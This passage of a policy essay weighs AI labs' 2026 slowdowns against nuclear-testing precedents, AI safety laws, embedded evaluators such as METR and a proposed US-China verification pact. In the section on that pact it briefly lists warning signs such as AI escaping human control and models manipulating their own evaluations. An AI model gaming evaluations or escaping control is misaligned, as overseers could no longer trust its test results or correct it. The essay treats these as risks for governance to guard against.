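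Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been about to spend its computing power on later stages of training anyway. A third replied that if the company were using a public promise as cover, someone inside would probably reveal it. Coxon's resignation makes this more plausible, because it showed that an employee would give up money to criticise the company in public. But outsiders still can't tell when Anthropic would have started training the model without safety concerns.

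Amodei answers the general charge by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to do what it thought was right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes does, but not always. Amodei also wants Congress to set minimum rules that states can exceed, and he opposes protecting companies from lawsuits merely because they follow those rules. A company that wanted regulation mainly as a shield would be unlikely to take these positions, though it could still want strict rules because smaller competitors would find them harder to meet.

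### Danger and the size of the lead

One explanation for the slowdowns is that evidence of danger finally mattered more than the race. OpenAI's pause fits this explanation best. The company slowed after its models attacked a real target and another model reached a threshold set in advance, while its main American competitor was saying it did not need to pause. Amodei's timing also fits, because he ruled out a slowdown in January and changed his mind after the summer. His view of the Chinese government did not change, and in November he still insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

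Alternatively, the companies may have given up only what their lead allowed. Amodei has partly endorsed this explanation. In Mowshowitz's summary of the November essay, one of Amodei's answers to the worry about China is that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that American companies had become less worried about China because they had made it harder for Chinese companies to train models on the outputs of American ones. The measures were also short enough to fit this explanation. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and Anthropic delayed another for six, while Epoch AI's smallest estimate of the gap is four months. Anthropic left the longer waiting period to a law that would bind its American competitors.

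The evidence of danger can explain why the companies slowed in 2026 and not earlier, but it doesn't explain why they slowed so little. Someone who believes that AI agents could take over the internet within a year would want more than a few days of extra time. The size of a company's lead explains this better, although its lead over other American companies probably mattered more than its lead over China. Anthropic could take several six-week delays before falling behind China, but two might put it behind OpenAI.

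Competition with China limited how far the companies could slow down, but they did not slow enough to reach that limit. Amodei cited China as a reason not to stop altogether, and it would become a practical obstacle if American companies agreed to slow by many months. In 2026 the fear of China was a reason not to start a pause, but under Lifland's plan it would determine when a pause had to end. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then to negotiate. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing.

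## Commitments that outsiders can check or enforce

OpenAI and Anthropic each began a slowdown unilaterally in 2026, and each can end it the same way. A law, a treaty or an outside inspector can limit that choice. Nuclear testing is a useful case for judging whether such limits make a commitment last longer, because the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing twice within five years, first through parallel announcements and then, for most kinds of test, by treaty.

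### The test moratorium and the 1963 treaty

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. Britain made the same offer, and both offers depended on Soviet restraint. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November and then stopped too, although the three governments had signed no agreement. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not resume testing unless the Western powers did.

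Each side could detect a test in the air from far away, because the explosion scattered radioactive debris that aircraft could collect. Small underground tests were harder to detect, since seismometers could not always tell them from earthquakes. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs designed a worldwide network of 160 to 170 land stations to identify most explosions above about five kilotons, but nobody built it. The moratorium also left open what counted as a test. While it lasted, Los Alamos carried out about 35 experiments that each released less fission energy than a pound of TNT. The US government did not regard these experiments as tests.

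The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded the first bomb of the new series on 1 September. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September and atmospheric tests the following April. By the end of October the Soviet series had included a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever tested. A series on that scale takes months to prepare, so Soviet officials must have started while the moratorium still held. American instruments that easily detected the explosions could not detect these preparations.

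On 5 August 1963 the same three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which came into force that October. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but permits underground tests that don't spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. The negotiators had tried to ban underground tests too, but the United States had come down only to seven inspections a year on each side's territory, and the Soviet Union would accept only two or three. The negotiators therefore banned the tests that each side could detect from outside, by collecting debris, listening for sound waves in the ocean and, within days of the treaty's taking effect, watching from American satellites. A country can withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

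The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, and none of them has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since. The treaty survived China's first nuclear test in 1964, although neither China nor France had signed it. It also survived minor breaches. In January 1965, debris from a Soviet underground explosion drifted over Japan, and the United States complained but stayed in the treaty.

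The treaty lasted partly because it required less than the moratorium, which had covered every test. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground, so they went on developing new weapons. By Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's standard, the treaty was much shallower than the moratorium. The two sides had also completed large test series in 1961 and 1962, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them. These differences make it impossible to say how much the treaty's legal force contributed. It does seem to have mattered that the treaty banned only what the parties could detect, because neither government had to wonder whether it alone was complying.

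A 1996 treaty also bans underground tests, but it has never come into force because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's worldwide network of sensors operates anyway, and it detected all six North Korean tests. By October 2025, no other country had openly tested since 1998. That month, President Trump said he had ordered American testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions, but President Putin then asked Russian officials for proposals on preparing their own tests. Whether the big powers refrain from underground testing therefore still depends largely on what each thinks the others are doing, as it did during the moratorium.

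### Laws that make companies keep their own rules

AI companies' safety policies began as voluntary documents. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives some of them legal weight. It applies in full to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law also prohibits materially false statements about whether a developer is following its framework, and protects employees who report serious dangers.

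The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. A fine that small would not by itself deter a company that thought it was about to lose a race, though the publicity might do more.

SB 53 sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, and it does not require the company to promise to stop at all. A company can rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law therefore makes it harder to ignore a promise secretly, but a company can still withdraw one openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Anthropic had written a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so breaking its old promise to pause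 would not automatically have been illegal.

Vague wording gives a company more room to interpret its own commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its own framework required for such strong cyber capabilities. OpenAI answered that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods. The state has to enforce a company's rules as the company wrote them, even where they are ambiguous.

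New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have gone further by forbidding companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, though it adds an oversight office and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. In early December 2026, the law was a few weeks from taking effect.

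The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on AI companies whatever they have promised. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply, but Meta refused. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and restrict the model or take it off the European market.

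| Law | Takes effect | Who sets the limit | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | The company, in its published framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | The company, in its published framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| European Union, AI Act | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | The law in general terms, with details in a voluntary code | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

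The European rules also bind Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, which removes part of the commercial reason for neglecting safety. But the rules apply mainly to models that companies put on the market. A company that expected to win a race by using a model in its own research could keep the model in the United States and not offer it in Europe.

### Using the race to argue against the laws

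Legislators who fear a rival can end a legal commitment by repealing the law. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines the argument they hear, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". This is the view that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. Companies make this argument as well as politicians. For example, OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

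Abiri attacks three assumptions behind deregulation and questions whether it delivers the security its supporters promise. He doesn't dispute that AI matters for national security.

The first assumption is that moving faster produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that fast, a country that gives up its safeguards to gain one takes a permanent loss for a temporary advantage. A supporter of racing could draw the opposite conclusion, that a country with such a small lead must not lose even a month of it. Abiri's reply is more persuasive against people who promise lasting dominance than against those who only want to avoid falling behind.

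Abiri also disputes the claim that regulation slows innovation. He argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty about their liability, and that environmental standards helped create the carmakers Tesla and BYD. But he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which are weak evidence about how long it takes to make an AI model safe. OpenAI's account of its August pause counts against his argument, because the company reported that security work came at great cost and delayed its research.

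The third assumption is that a country is safer if it races without rules. Abiri thinks deregulation would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spread the ability to make biological weapons after that, and eventually lead countries to deploy AGI they can't control. Some of the safeguards he has in mind, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would protect people no matter which country built the model an attacker used. They would put a country at little disadvantage in a race, so fear of China doesn't seem to justify giving them up.

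Congress has twice refused to override the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. Supporters warned that without it America would lose the AI arms race to China. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, after objections that it would prevent states from protecting groups such as children and artists. Republican leaders then tried to put a similar measure in the annual defence bill but gave up in early December.

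On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that described the country as racing adversaries for supremacy in AI. It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's took effect three weeks later. According to Amodei's outline of November 2026, Congress had yet to write federal safety rules for frontier AI.

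The argument that the US is racing China had more effect on what the laws contain than on whether they survive. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill after the campaign described earlier, in which investors warned that it would help China. SB 53 was its milder successor. Opponents also gave many other reasons for resisting these bills, including the burden on startups, so fear of China doesn't fully explain why they were weakened.

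The same fear can also lead a government to restrict AI. In June 2026 the Trump administration, which generally favours deregulation, barred foreigners from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two new Anthropic models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic suspended access for everybody the next day, and the government lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) lists anxiety about China's access to advanced AI among the motives behind American policy at the time. The government had shown that it could stop a release almost overnight, a far stronger check than SB 53. But as Chatham House points out, a restriction just before release does not slow development of the next model.

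The administration's general rule for testing models was much weaker. In an order of 2 June, the administration asked companies to submit new models voluntarily for 30 days of safety tests before release. The testing period had reportedly been 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Laws that require a company to follow its own policy work only if somebody can find out what the company is doing. Anthropic took a step towards making that possible on 18 September 2026, when it hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators have access comparable to an employee's. They can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk to staff. Their tasks include verifying that the company is keeping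 its safety commitments. Nobody has yet set standards for what they should see or how they should report it.

Anthropic pays Accenture for this work but says that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. An evaluator that depends on a company for income has a reason to avoid offending it. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's data in the autumn, took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

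In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can remove confidential information from them. These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their whole review, although it didn't and removed nothing. But they had seen only the company's internal risk report. Once METR gained access to more sensitive evidence, Anthropic had more that it wanted to keep unpublished.

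METR's larger investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The investigators interviewed about fifteen staff members and studied training data, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. They also learned when each internal model became available to most employees, which outsiders can't tell from release dates. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

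This access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. The public version of its August risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, the company put its central estimate just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR judged that the public report had understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a doubling in the pace of progress. The public sentence may have been true, so only someone who had read both versions could have objected to it.

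METR cannot force Anthropic to change anything, but its criticism has sometimes had an effect. METR found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because Anthropic overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. In November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold. The review may have contributed, though the company cited its own expectations for future models as the reason.

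The redactions limit what outsiders can conclude. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The test scores it could publish suggest 1.9 times, and other reasonable analyses of them give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the team settled on about two because of evidence that readers can't see, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

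Anthropic also controlled parts of the investigation. Bot Mutiny reports that the company could refuse individual requests, and that midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Without such a check, outsiders have trouble judging promises to put more effort into safety, such as the one Anthropic made in November when it moved more than 100 technical staff. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions might affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

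A legislature could obtain the redacted material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. Members could examine the evidence in private, so Anthropic's competitors would not learn from it. Anthropic cannot simply decline a subpoena, whereas it invited METR in and can presumably ask it to leave.

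### A pact between countries that distrust each other

American evaluators in San Francisco do not reassure the US government about a laboratory in Beijing, or the Chinese government about one in San Francisco. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes an agreement for this situation. Shlomit Wagman is a Harvard fellow who used to lead the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that don't meet them.

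Wagman thinks the two governments share an interest in preventing a few catastrophes, including AI that escapes human control or helps someone make a biological weapon. They would agree in advance on warning signs that such a capability was near. These might include AI doing much more of the work of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their evaluations, or an unusual increase in computing power use. If the signs appeared before adequate safeguards did, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Wagman would not ask them to agree on a speed for AI or on values such as privacy.

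This plan doesn't require either country to slow down now, so it is easier to accept than an immediate pause. The countries would also argue about how dangerous the technology has become rather than about who is ahead. Wagman's brake would apply to leaders and followers alike, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay ends when the company stops believing it has a lead.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. Her aim is to make cheating detectable and costly enough that complying is the better choice. A little algebra shows what this requires. Suppose a country gains G if it cheats without being caught and loses L if it is caught, and the chance of detection is p. Cheating doesn't pay if

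pL > (1 − p)G

which means that p must be greater than G/(G + L). If the penalty is three times the prize, a detection rate above 25 percent is enough. If the prize is ten and the penalty only three, inspectors must catch more than 77 percent of cheating. People who think that superintelligence would give its owner lasting dominance believe in a very large prize, so they should demand very good verification. Detection must also come early. A country that discovered a secret nuclear test could answer with tests of its own, but discovering a secret superintelligence might be too late to help.

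Computing power is the easiest of Wagman's signs to watch from outside. The largest training runs take place in data centres that use a lot of electricity and are big enough for satellites to photograph. Inspectors could also count the specialised chips. An agreement that limited only computing power would resemble the 1963 treaty, because each side would give up only what the other could observe.

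The danger may grow without a visible increase in computing power. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration had not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Inspectors who counted only chips would therefore have missed the change that most alarmed Amodei and that Wagman puts first among her warning signs. The same chips can serve customers, train a model or run thousands of automated AI researchers, so inspectors would face the same dual-use problem as under the Biological Weapons Convention.

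To tell these uses apart, inspectors would have to see inside the companies. METR did so for eleven weeks with Anthropic's cooperation, and still found it plausible that the pace was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If an agreement had required a pause once the pace doubled, one government could have cited that range to demand a pause and the other could have cited it to refuse. Anthropic would be very unlikely to show Chinese inspectors the evidence it removed from METR's report, and Chinese companies would be just as reluctant to open their records to American inspectors.
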